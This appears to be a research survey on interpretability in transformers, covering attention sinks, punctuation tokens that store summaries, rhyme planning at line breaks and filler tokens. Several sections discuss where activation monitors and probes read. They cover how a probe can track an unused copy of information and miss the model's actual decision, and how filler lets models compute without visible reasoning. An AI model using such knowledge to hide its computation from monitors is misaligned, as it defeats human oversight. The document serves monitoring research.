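Text-to-image diffusion transformers start from noise and repeatedly refine it into a picture. In Qwen-Image, a language model first processes the prompt inside a chat template. The image generator receives the prompt's tokens followed by five template tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Text and image tokens attend to one another in a single sequence.

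In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that with the prompt "An apple", 23 percent of the image tokens' attention went to the five template tokens and 2 percent to the two prompt tokens. Over 553 short prompts, each template token received on average 6.4 times as much attention as a prompt token. On prompts averaging 82 tokens, the prompt as a whole received more attention than the template, but the ratio per token rose to 7.2.

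The template tokens contain little about the prompt when they enter the generator. Li and colleagues averaged them over 100 prompts and substituted the average for the real ones in 40 other prompts. The median similarity between the pictures with and without the replacement was 0.99, though a few pictures made with the replacement showed the wrong object.

Li and colleagues argue that the template tokens become registers for the object's identity inside the generator. Their best evidence comes from blocking these tokens' attention. The apple still appeared when the template tokens couldn't attend to the prompt, but it disappeared when they couldn't attend to the image tokens, once the block covered the first two layers. They conclude that the prompt's meaning enters the image tokens in the first layer, that the template tokens pick it up from there in the second, and that later image layers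 read it back from the template.

They also copied the queries, keys and values of individual heads from a run that was drawing a banana into one that was drawing an apple. When they started with the heads that attend most to the prompt tokens, they failed to produce a banana. When they started with the heads that attend least, copying about 18 percent of the 1,440 heads was enough.

This is good evidence that later layers don't depend on rereading the prompt. The evidence that the template tokens store the object is weaker, because neither experiment changes only what those tokens store. Copying a head also copies its activity at image positions. Stopping the template tokens from attending to the image forces their attention elsewhere and gives them unusual values, and Fesser and colleagues found that unusual values cause damage even at a sink that normally does nothing. A cleaner test would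 be to copy only the template tokens' vectors from the banana run, after the second layer.

In a pruning experiment, switching off 288 heads for most of the denoising steps lowered the generator's score on a test of whether it draws the requested objects. The score fell from 76.1 to 75.5 without the heads that attend most to the prompt, to 69.6 without those that attend most to the template, and to 51.3 when the heads were chosen at random. Template-reading heads therefore matter more than prompt-reading ones, but other heads must matter more still. Li and colleagues identify a group that attends only between image tokens and keeps the image coherent.

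### How far this carries over to language models

Fesser and colleagues tested vision transformers and toy models. The do-nothing kind of sink carries over well to language models, since researchers have found small value vectors at the first token in many of them. Wong and colleagues found further sinks in the middle layers of several Qwen models and a DeepSeek model. These sinks can appear anywhere in a long piece of reasoning, usually at tokens with little meaning. They last for between 2 and 22 layers, during which their value vectors are also unusually short. In diffusion language models, which fill in text in any order, the main sink moves around during generation, but *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that it consistently has the smallest norm in the value space.

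A patch in a vision transformer can attend to the whole image, but the first token in a language model can attend only to itself. If the model always begins with the same start token, then at each layer that token's vectors are the same for every prompt, so it can broadcast a constant but can't store anything about the prompt. The same is true of any fixed template tokens before the user's text. Only later sinks, such as a comma or the template tokens after the user's message, could hold information about the prompt.

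*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes later sinks that behave much like broadcasters. In one layer 3 head of Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model, two tokens acted as sinks. The head's outputs fell into two groups, depending on which sink each token had attended to, and similar groups were still visible in layer 17. Zhang and colleagues call the vector shared within each group a tag.

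They also worked out mathematically how a model could use tags. Given a list of numbers containing a separator, a two-layer attention model can average only the numbers after the separator. In the first layer, those numbers attend to the separator and receive its tag. In the second, the model attends only to the tagged numbers. The tag can be the same on every input and still carry information, because only some positions receive it. A broadcast vector that doesn't vary between pictures could be informative in the same way if some patches receive more of it than others.

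A later version of the paper, published as *Attention Sinks*, identifies punctuation marks as common prompt-dependent sinks. It also reports that probes can decode information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. Decoding doesn't show that models use the tags, and the 2025 preprint's evidence that they do is indirect. Compression methods that destroyed some of Phi-3 Medium's sinks also made it worse at learning from examples in the prompt, but compression changes much more than the sinks.

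*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that process several types of input and found that the value vectors at sinks are short but still structured. Shifting head outputs towards the sink's value improved performance, which suggests that a short value can act as a weak shared signal. These sinks don't clearly belong to either of the two kinds.

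Do-nothing sinks are well established in language models, while broadcasting at delimiters is plausible but much less thoroughly tested. Both kinds of sink differ from the dots where DeepSeek V3 computes intermediate results.

### Attention as a guide to where a monitor should read

In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that attention shows which tokens matter, using π0.5, a robotics model that plans 50 movements at a time with one token for each. Earlier researchers had called the first and last of these tokens sinks and used them to decide how many movements to carry out before planning again. Zheng and colleagues found that the two tokens together got 5.4 percent of the attention going to movement tokens, only slightly more than an equal share of 4 percent, and that the excess came from the model's encoding of position. Their value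 vectors had normal length, yet zeroing them changed the robot's success rate by less than 4 points. Replacing the values of two less conspicuous tokens near the start of the plan with values from another scene lowered it by 28 points.

Zeroing the start token's value vector raised the success rate by 13 points in one run and 6 in another, even though the token looked like a do-nothing sink, with heavy attention and a short value vector. A sink with a short value vector can therefore still affect the result, particularly when many positions attend to it in every layer.

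Attention can still be a useful signal for a monitor. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a detector for false answers using only the amount of attention that each head's strongest sinks receive. It outperformed other attention-based detectors in most of their tests, on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The detector relied most on sinks with large value vectors, though they caution that this is a correlation.

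They also found that the strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, typically at the start token. The weaker a sink was, the more likely it was to be in the model's answer, especially on maths problems. A monitor that read activations only at the most-attended token would therefore usually read the same vector, whatever the prompt.

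## Commas and full stops that summarise what came before

Language models also use punctuation to store information about the text before it. Tigges and colleagues described this in 2023 and called it the summarisation motif. In their sentiment tasks, the models gathered the sentiment of a phrase at a nearby token with no sentiment of its own, and later positions read it from there.

The summarising token can also be a word. On the film review, GPT-2 small copied the sentiment of "incredible" and "enjoyed" to the second "movie", at position 15, and at "is" it then read the sentiment from all three words. Commas mattered in a harder task with a larger model.

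### Sentiment stored at a comma

The harder task used a short story about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict how one of them feels. Tigges and colleagues gave this task to Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous".

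They then ran a second story with the preferences reversed and patched value vectors from it into the first. This patch could change a head's output $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ by changing the values or by causing later layers to attend elsewhere. To rule out the second, they froze every attention weight $A_{ij}$ at its original level. With the weights frozen, if a head gives a comma a weight of 0.4 and the patch moves the comma's value from −1 to 1 along the sentiment direction, the head's output moves by 0.8 in that direction.

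| What they patched | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, such as "John hates parties," | −75% |
| The words only | −38% |
| The two commas only | −37% |

So the commas carried about as much of the effect as the words did. The two stories differ only in the preferences, so the commas' values could differ only because the model had copied information to them from the words. Freezing attention also prevents the model from compensating, for example by attending more to "hates" when the comma's values are unusual. The figures therefore measure how much information normally flows through the commas, and losing the commas might affect the model less than the figures suggest.

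The share also grew with distance. Tigges and colleagues put a full stop after each preference and added irrelevant sentences about hats. With no added text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. This suggests that punctuation matters more in long prompts, but the result comes from one model and one story template. The ratio could also have risen because the phrases lost influence while the full stops' influence stayed the same.

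Commas mattered in real film reviews too. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent and the logit difference by 71 percent. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much, but the logit difference by only 18 percent, about a quarter as much.

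In a separate test, replacing each comma's whole vector with the average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points. The average vector should still work as an attention sink, so the drop probably comes from losing content specific to each review.

### How much of the preceding text can be recovered

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much context a model stores at each token, whatever the topic. Their method has three steps:

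1. Take one token's vectors from every layer and combine them into a single vector $e_i$.
2. Give $e_i$ to a trainable copy of the model, which tries to reconstruct all the text before that token.
3. Score the token by the reconstruction loss, $C_i = -\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$. A lower score means that more of the context can be recovered.

On Wikipedia text, determiners (words like "the") and punctuation had the lowest average loss in every OPT, Phi and Llama model tested. Nouns had some of the highest average losses.

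McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found something similar in seven models, the largest being Gemma-3-27b. They trained a small transformer to reconstruct a sentence from a single layer's vector at the full stop. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it was right every time, in every model and at all five depths tested. It usually reconstructed more than 85 percent of word lists and more than half of the complex sentences, counting only word-for-word matches.

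There were only about 100,000 possible simple sentences (built from 80 nouns and 16 verbs), so the decoder needed about 17 bits from a vector with thousands of entries. Recovery was already perfect after the first layer, which suggests that one round of attention over a few words puts enough information in the vector for a trained decoder to identify the sentence.

Neither experiment shows that the models use what the decoders recover. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, since their decoder was a new network and not part of the model. They then edited the internal vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, while it did arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks. When they changed which word or number was present, editing only the vector at that token worked almost as well as also editing the vectors at every later token. When they changed a word's role, such as which noun an adjective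 described, editing only the vector at that token worked much worse.

GPT-OSS-20b therefore seems to get a word's identity mostly from the word's own position, while it spreads information about sentence structure over several positions. The copy of the words stored at a full stop may be readable but not very important to how the model does these tasks.

### Deleting punctuation from the text

To see whether models depend on these tokens, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted some of them from two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. BABILong-4k scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. Stopwords are common function words such as "the" and "and". In one condition, GPT-4o deleted only the stopwords and punctuation that it judged unnecessary to the meaning. The table gives accuracy in percent:

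| Benchmark and model | Original | No articles | No punctuation | No stopwords | Neither stopwords nor punctuation | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 35.6 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
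| **BABILong-4k** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 38.6 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 36.8 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 38.9 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Nearly every deletion lowered the score. Removing punctuation reduced scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong-4k, as one would expect if models rely on punctuation more over long distances.

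But deleting a comma also changes the text. Without full stops, a reader has to guess where each fact ends, and without "in" or "on", a question can become ambiguous for any reader. GPT-4o's selective deletions were meant to avoid this, but in some cases they did more damage than deleting all stopwords and punctuation. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 30.8 percent on BABILong-4k after GPT-4o's deletions and 32.2 percent after full deletion. Lost storage can't easily explain that, since full deletion should remove every token that GPT-4o removed and more. Patching avoids the problem because it leaves the text unchanged.

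The small losses on MMLU also suggest that models can work without storing information at these tokens. If a comma is missing, the model may be able to gather the same information at the next word.

### Necessary and sufficient punctuation in logic puzzles

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested punctuation on puzzles like "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The answer is true, false or unknown. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model until each got at least 93 percent right, then set vectors to zero at one layer at a time:

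- Punctuation is **necessary** at a layer if accuracy collapses when the vectors at full stops and question marks are zero and all the others are intact.
- It is **sufficient** at a layer if accuracy stays high when every other vector is zero.

Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers and one of DeepSeek's 24. In Gemma it was sufficient in three layers, but not necessary in any of those three.

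The five GPT-2 layers are weaker evidence for summaries than they seem, because they are the last five and keeping only the question mark was enough in all of them. The question comes at the end of the prompt, so the question mark is probably the last token, where a model like GPT-2 normally produces its answer. The information has to be there by the last few layers. Full stops were necessary in the first five layers but not sufficient in any of them.

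Gemma's result is puzzling for the same reason. If Gemma produced its answer at the question mark, the answer depended only on that token's vector in the last layer, so punctuation should have been both necessary and sufficient there. Gemma's prompts may have ended with some other token, in which case part of the difference between the models comes from how the prompts were formatted.

Zeroing also puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use. A zeroed token still takes part in attention. Its key is roughly zero, so its matching score is about 0 and its weight before normalisation is about $e^0 = 1$. A token that normally scores −5 has a weight of $e^{-5} \approx 0.007$, so zeroing it would greatly increase the attention it gets. If a full stop is a do-nothing sink, zeroing it could cause damage even though it stored nothing.

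These states behave strangely in one of Chauhan and colleagues' results. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when the question mark was the only token left, but it gradually fell as they restored the normal activations of more and more of the other tokens while keeping the full stops at zero.

Chauhan and colleagues also tried replacing a vector with one from another prompt instead of with zeros. They swapped the vector at the first full stop, after "Dave is nice", for the one after "Ben is purple", and asked whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the other prompt jumped from about 20 to about 60 percent at layer 4, then fell back. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it hardly changed at any layer in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the vectors at the words of the first sentence had lost most of its effect by about the same layer, as one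 would expect if the information had moved to the full stop by then.

This is reasonably good evidence that two of the models summarise a sentence at its full stop and that the third does not, at least on these puzzles. The cause of the difference is unclear. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that it may depend on how much text each model can handle, which they say is least for GPT-2 and most for Gemma, but their comparison lists 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. They also suggest that the cause could be Gemma's training, which taught it to imitate a larger model. Fine-tuning is another possibility, because they retrained all of GPT-2's weights but trained only small added matrices in the other two.

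### Larger models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, patched the much larger Llama 2 models. They asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" were true, and copied in vectors from a prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, patching the full stop moved the answer towards "true". The same happened in the 70-billion-parameter model for statements about cities, but not for statements about what Spanish words mean. So where a summary forms can depend on the task, even within one model.

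More recent work suggests that the end of a unit of text may matter more than the punctuation there. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) patched four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts state whether A and B are true, define C in terms of them, and ask for C. The largest effects were at the tokens that end each part of the prompt: the word "True" or "False" in a fact, the end of the definition, and the final "is".

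The early effect at "True" or "False" is unavoidable because only that word differs between the two prompts. The effect at the end of the definition, in the middle layers, is better evidence of a summary. Among the model families, Qwen3 showed the strongest effects at the facts, and Llama-3.1-8B showed the earliest shift to the question. Chen and colleagues also found attention heads in early layers that focus on commas, apparently to mark where one part ends and the next begins, so a comma can help a model without storing a summary.

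Models can also be trained to store content at separators. *Sep-Latent* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on written reasoning while reducing the attention that the ordinary words in each step could receive. This pushed the models to store the result of a step in the comma, full stop or line break after it. At the same time, the models were trained to generate vectors that matched those separators instead of writing out the reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 56.8 percent of school maths problems using an average of 5.4 tokens, compared with 56.2 percent using 25.3 tokens when it wrote out its reasoning. When trained without the attention reduction, it solved 50.7 percent.

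Token positions that are useful to monitor in GPT-2 or Pythia may therefore not be useful in Gemma, or even in the same model after further training. Anyone who wants a monitor to use summaries has to find them in the model being monitored, on the kind of text that model will process.

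## Rhyme plans at the end of a line: decodable but often unused

A model can store a summary of earlier text at a full stop. At a line break in a poem, it might also store information about text it hasn't written yet. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of this, because the first line determines the rhyme but the rhyming word doesn't appear until the end of the second.

### The finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku

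In 2025 Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the first. A model could improvise, choosing the last word only when it gets there, or it could plan by choosing a candidate last word in advance and writing a line that leads up to it.

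The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to express a model's computation in terms of many separate features, each ideally standing for one concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. The researchers then suppressed both features and added one for "green" at each token position in turn, which changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. On a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. Changing the features also changed the wording before the rhyme. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit".

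This is good causal evidence of planning at a nearly meaningless token, but it comes from one closed model. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Several groups have since looked for this kind of planning in open models.

### What a probe can read at the line break

Ma and Rui generated 1,200 couplets, deleted the second lines and had each model write its own. For every layer $\ell$ and several positions $i$, they trained a linear probe on the model's activation $h_{\ell,i}$:

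$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_{\ell,i} + b)$$

The output $p$ gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the target was the rhyme word the model went on to write. Each probe was trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on the other 200.

As a negative control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text to predict the token $k$ places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as $k$ grew, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far more accurately than such guessing would.

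The control shows that models don't generally store a readable forecast of the text eight tokens ahead, but the couplet probe may not be reading a forecast either, because rhyme words are much easier to guess than ordinary words. If the first line ended in "fright", a probe could learn to guess "night" or "light" from a vector that only recorded "fright".

Comparing neighbouring positions is more informative, and it shows that larger models concentrate rhyme information at the line break. In the largest models, the first token of the second line was much less useful to a probe than the line break before it. If each position just accumulated context, the two would be about equally useful. The biggest gap in accuracy at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was indistinguishable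 from zero, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

### Only one of these models uses it

In the patching experiment, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied an activation from one prompt's run into the other's and sampled the second line 20 times per pair. A patch succeeded if the new line rhymed with the word from the prompt that supplied the activation. For example, "and hoped that someone would appear" counted as a success when the activation came from the "fear" prompt.

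In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the rhyme word worked very well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same depth. Its effect peaked at layer 33, at the 63 percent mentioned earlier (95 percent confidence interval: 48 to 78 percent). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, and their individual rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent.

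The two curves cross because the model copies the rhyme from one position to the other:

1. Before the copying, a patch at "fright" changes what the model later copies to the line break. A patch at the line break does little, because the original rhyme has yet to arrive there from the unpatched word.
2. Around layers 28 to 30, attention heads at the line break read the rhyme from the word.
3. After that, a patch at "fright" comes too late, and a patch at the line break changes the copy that later tokens read.

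Ma and Rui also patched every layer at once, which deals with the worry that a single-layer patch might miss a copy the model uses elsewhere. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme:

| Model | Rhyme word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
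| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word alone kept changing the rhyme in layers well past the point where it stopped doing so in Gemma-3-27B. So when the rhyme word and the copy at the line break disagree, the word determines the rhyme. These models may still keep the copy as a backup, which would have no visible effect while the rhyme word is intact.

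It isn't clear why Gemma-3-27B differs from the other models. Tokenization alone doesn't explain it. Gemma-3 models have a separate token for the line break, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge it with the comma before it, but the smaller Gemma-3 models don't use that separate token. Gemma-3-27B doesn't use the comma, since patching there had almost no effect.

### Five heads that copy the rhyme

To find out how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the line break to the rhyme word. For three heads, at least 95 percent of their attention was on that word. Patching any single head's output at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching the top five switched the rhyme in 46 percent of lines.

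A head's output at the line break can differ between two runs for reasons other than what it reads from the rhyme word. Ma and Rui isolated that route with a two-stage version of patching:

1. They ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's vector replaced, and saved what each head then wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the original prompt again without that replacement, and inserted the saved outputs of the chosen heads.

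With the five heads, 57 percent of lines switched, about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the line break's whole vector at the best layer. All five are in layers 28 and 30. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the components that process each position separately. The estimate is rough because it comes from the same five pairs. Adding more heads also reduced the effect, to 32 percent with fifteen.

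A search can easily miss a real mechanism. Single-head patches failed here, so someone who tested the heads one by one would have concluded that none of them mattered.

### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using steering vectors instead of patches. To steer from rhymes with "pain" to rhymes with "sick", they averaged the activations at one position over 85 lines of each kind, took the difference between the two averages and multiplied it by 1.5. They then added the result to the activations at that position while the model wrote a second line for a new prompt.

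Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui, who also repeated their own experiment with steering and saw the same shift between positions. Size alone is unlikely to explain which models use the line break, since Gemma2 9B uses it and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model does not.

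Maar and colleagues also found two heads in Gemma2 9B, in layers 30 and 31, that attend almost exclusively to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line. They steered the model at the line break and recorded these heads' outputs. Inserting those outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect on the next word in four couplets. The heads usually mattered only towards the end of the line, but their attention pattern was the same throughout, so an attention map would not show when the model uses the plan.

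Because these heads read both positions, some of the rhyme information can bypass the line break. Maar and colleagues suggest that this is why steering there works slightly less well than steering at the rhyme word. A monitor at the line break in such a model would cover the main route but miss any information that bypasses the line break.

### Planning that grows with scale

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that decoding a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model planned it. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its tokens far in advance, though the task needs no planning. They count an internal representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the words before it so that the planned word fits (backward planning).

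They found both in a simple case. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to say "accountant" should first say "an". Of the five Qwen3 models whose features they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did so reliably, and the two smallest always chose "a". When a model chose "an", features for "accountant" were active at "is". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Amplifying them where a model had failed to choose "an" made it more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. So a model can hold information about a coming word at "is", another token with little meaning of its own, and use that information to choose the article.

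The couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a new one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the steered and original lines and had the model fill it in while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for the steered and original lines, so the steered lines didn't seem to lead up to it any better.

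Maar and colleagues found more support for backward planning with a different test. They removed the first line as well as the last word, stopped steering, and had the model complete what was left. All 23 models still produced a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance. Both results can be right, because Hanna and Ameisen left the model with strong direct information about the rhyme, which could hide a small effect of the wording, while Maar and colleagues removed that information. A plan probably does affect the rest of the line, but only weakly in most of these models.

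Hanna and Ameisen's account of the larger Qwen3 models also helps explain why they can rhyme without a plan at the line break. Near the end of the second line, features that indicate an approaching line ending cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. The model doesn't have to prepare the rhyme earlier because the necessary information is still in the KV cache.

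### A replication that moved to a different token

Small models have produced the clearest negative results. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally presented experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the Claude finding. In one experiment, the prompt stopped just before the rhyme word. Adding a feature for "around" at the last token of the prompt raised that word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46 percent, while adding it anywhere else did nothing. A July 2026 correction pointed out that the intervention worked at the final prompt token and that the line break had no causal effect.

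The difference matters because an edit just before the output can directly influence the next word, whether or not the model had planned anything. Jacopin's follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested this by ending the prompt at the line break, so the model had to write the whole last line. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the "around" feature there made "around" the first word of 703 out of 720 lines. One typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." The edit strongly affected the next token, but Jacopin detected no effect on the rhyme six words later.

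The raw count of lines ending in the target rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of those lines repeated the inserted word at the end. Without them, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference well within chance.

This fits the earlier result that replacing the line break's whole state in the same model left the rhyme unchanged, even though that state varied measurably with the previous line's ending. But the model rhymed in only about 28 percent of lines in that test, so it may have done little planning. The result is weak evidence about models the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

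Jacopin also reported that six other methods, including steering and patching, never produced the target rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. Several edited the final prompt token. Maar and colleagues edited the end of the first line and succeeded with models as small as 1 billion parameters, so the position may explain much of the disagreement.

### What this means for a monitor

A probe at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B would predict the coming rhyme well, but editing the line break's vector to prevent certain endings would have almost no effect. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model chooses the rhyme there. Gemma-3-27B also has a strong signal at the line break, and in that model the same edits would work, so an operator can't tell from the probe score alone whether the edits will be effective.

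The best position to intervene depends on the layer. In Gemma-3-27B, it is the rhyme word at layer 10 and the line break at layer 35. If someone finds the best position at one layer and then moves the monitor to another layer, the monitor could read a vector that no longer affects the output, or doesn't affect it yet. The best position can also differ between models in one family, as it does between Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B.

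Even so, a monitor only has to predict behaviour, so when the thing to detect is already in the input, a copy of that information that the model doesn't use is often good enough. For example, a monitor for requests for help with cyberattacks can use any position that reliably records the request, as long as the model and the kind of text stay close to what the probe was trained on.

Decodability is much less reassuring when the monitor has to detect a decision that the visible text doesn't reveal. An unused copy at the line break records how the first line ended, which predicts the rhyme only as long as the model rhymes with that line. When Ma and Rui replace the vector for "fright" in a late layer of Llama-3.1-70B, the model can switch to rhyming with "fear". The line break's vectors at that layer and all earlier ones stay the same, so a probe on them would still predict "night".

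Nobody patches a deployed model this way, but further training could have the same effect. An operator who relies on such a copy therefore needs to retest the probe after every update, on cases where the model's behaviour differs from what the prompt suggests.

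## Filler tokens that improve answers without written reasoning

Filler tokens are dots, numbers or other irrelevant text that a researcher puts between a question and its answer, usually while stopping the model from writing out any reasoning. If a model gets more questions right with filler than without it, it may be using the extra positions to work on the question. Evidence in 2023 suggested that language models couldn't do this, but by the end of 2025 several of the best ones could.

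### Early experiments with dots

Models usually answer better after writing out their reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the words matter or the extra tokens simply give the model more computation. They replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model with a row of ellipses, up to the length of the longest of 100 reasoning samples for the same question. They saw no gain in accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, and a slight drop on some.

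Filler had little room to help on most of these tests. The model got 96 percent of the easy science questions right without written reasoning. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points on algebra word problems, but on the other seven tests it added less than 5 points or lowered the score. So the experiment showed that one model didn't benefit from dots on these questions, but left open whether a transformer could learn to benefit from them.

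Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, answered that question by training small models from scratch. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero when each digit position is summed separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, the second digits also add up to 10, and both sums end in 0.

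A transformer can solve this at a row of dots in three steps:

1. In one layer, each dot attends to a pair of inputs and computes their sum. Four inputs make six pairs, and the dot for 73 and 27 gets 90.
2. In the next layer, each dot attends to the inputs again and checks whether a third one cancels its sum. The input 10 cancels 90.
3. In a later layer, the answer position attends to the dots and outputs "True" if any of them found a match.

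The models had four layers and 34 million parameters, and trained on 10 million problems. With 12 inputs of three digits each, models with dots solved every test problem. Models without dots solved only 66 percent, which is close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as many steps. With six inputs, models could learn the task with or without dots.

To check whether the dots contained useful intermediate results, Pfau and colleagues froze all of the model except the last attention layer, which they retrained to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98 percent when the layer had access to 60 percent of them.

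In their other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count how many pairs of inputs add up to zero, but the inputs' digits have been shifted. Only the last token of the problem specifies which shift to undo, so the model can't work out the answer as it reads. This is similar to giving a model a long document and asking a question about it only at the end. The best of five runs scored 93.6 percent with filler and 78.7 percent without.

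The models learned to use dots for 3SUM only with very specific training data. Half of the training sequences contained dots, and the other half contained a written solution listing the pair sums in a fixed order. Each sum depends only on the inputs, so the model can compute them all at once. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71 percent in all three runs, no better than without dots.

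Pfau and colleagues also tried training on written solutions closer to human reasoning, which check the second digits of a triple only if the first digits add up to zero. Eight of nine runs failed to learn to use the dots. The ninth still scored 93 percent with a tenth of its dots, so it hardly used them. Since ordinary text contains much more of this step-by-step reasoning, they thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although nothing in the architecture prevented it.

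### More work in each layer, but no more layers

Filler tokens give a model more positions where it can compute in parallel, but they don't give it more layers. As a simplified example, suppose a model has five layers and can do one addition at each position in each layer. It has to add eight numbers and answer immediately. If it works only at the answer position, it needs seven layers to do the seven additions, two more than it has. With four dots as filler, it can add the numbers in pairs at the dots in layer 1, combine the four sums into two in layer 2, and compute the total at the answer position in layer 3.

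Dots don't help with a chain of seven steps in which each step needs the previous result and no shortcut exists. Each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so the chain needs seven layers however many positions there are. Written reasoning avoids this limit because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so later steps can use the results already written. But many problems that people solve step by step can be regrouped like the addition, so filler can help with those.

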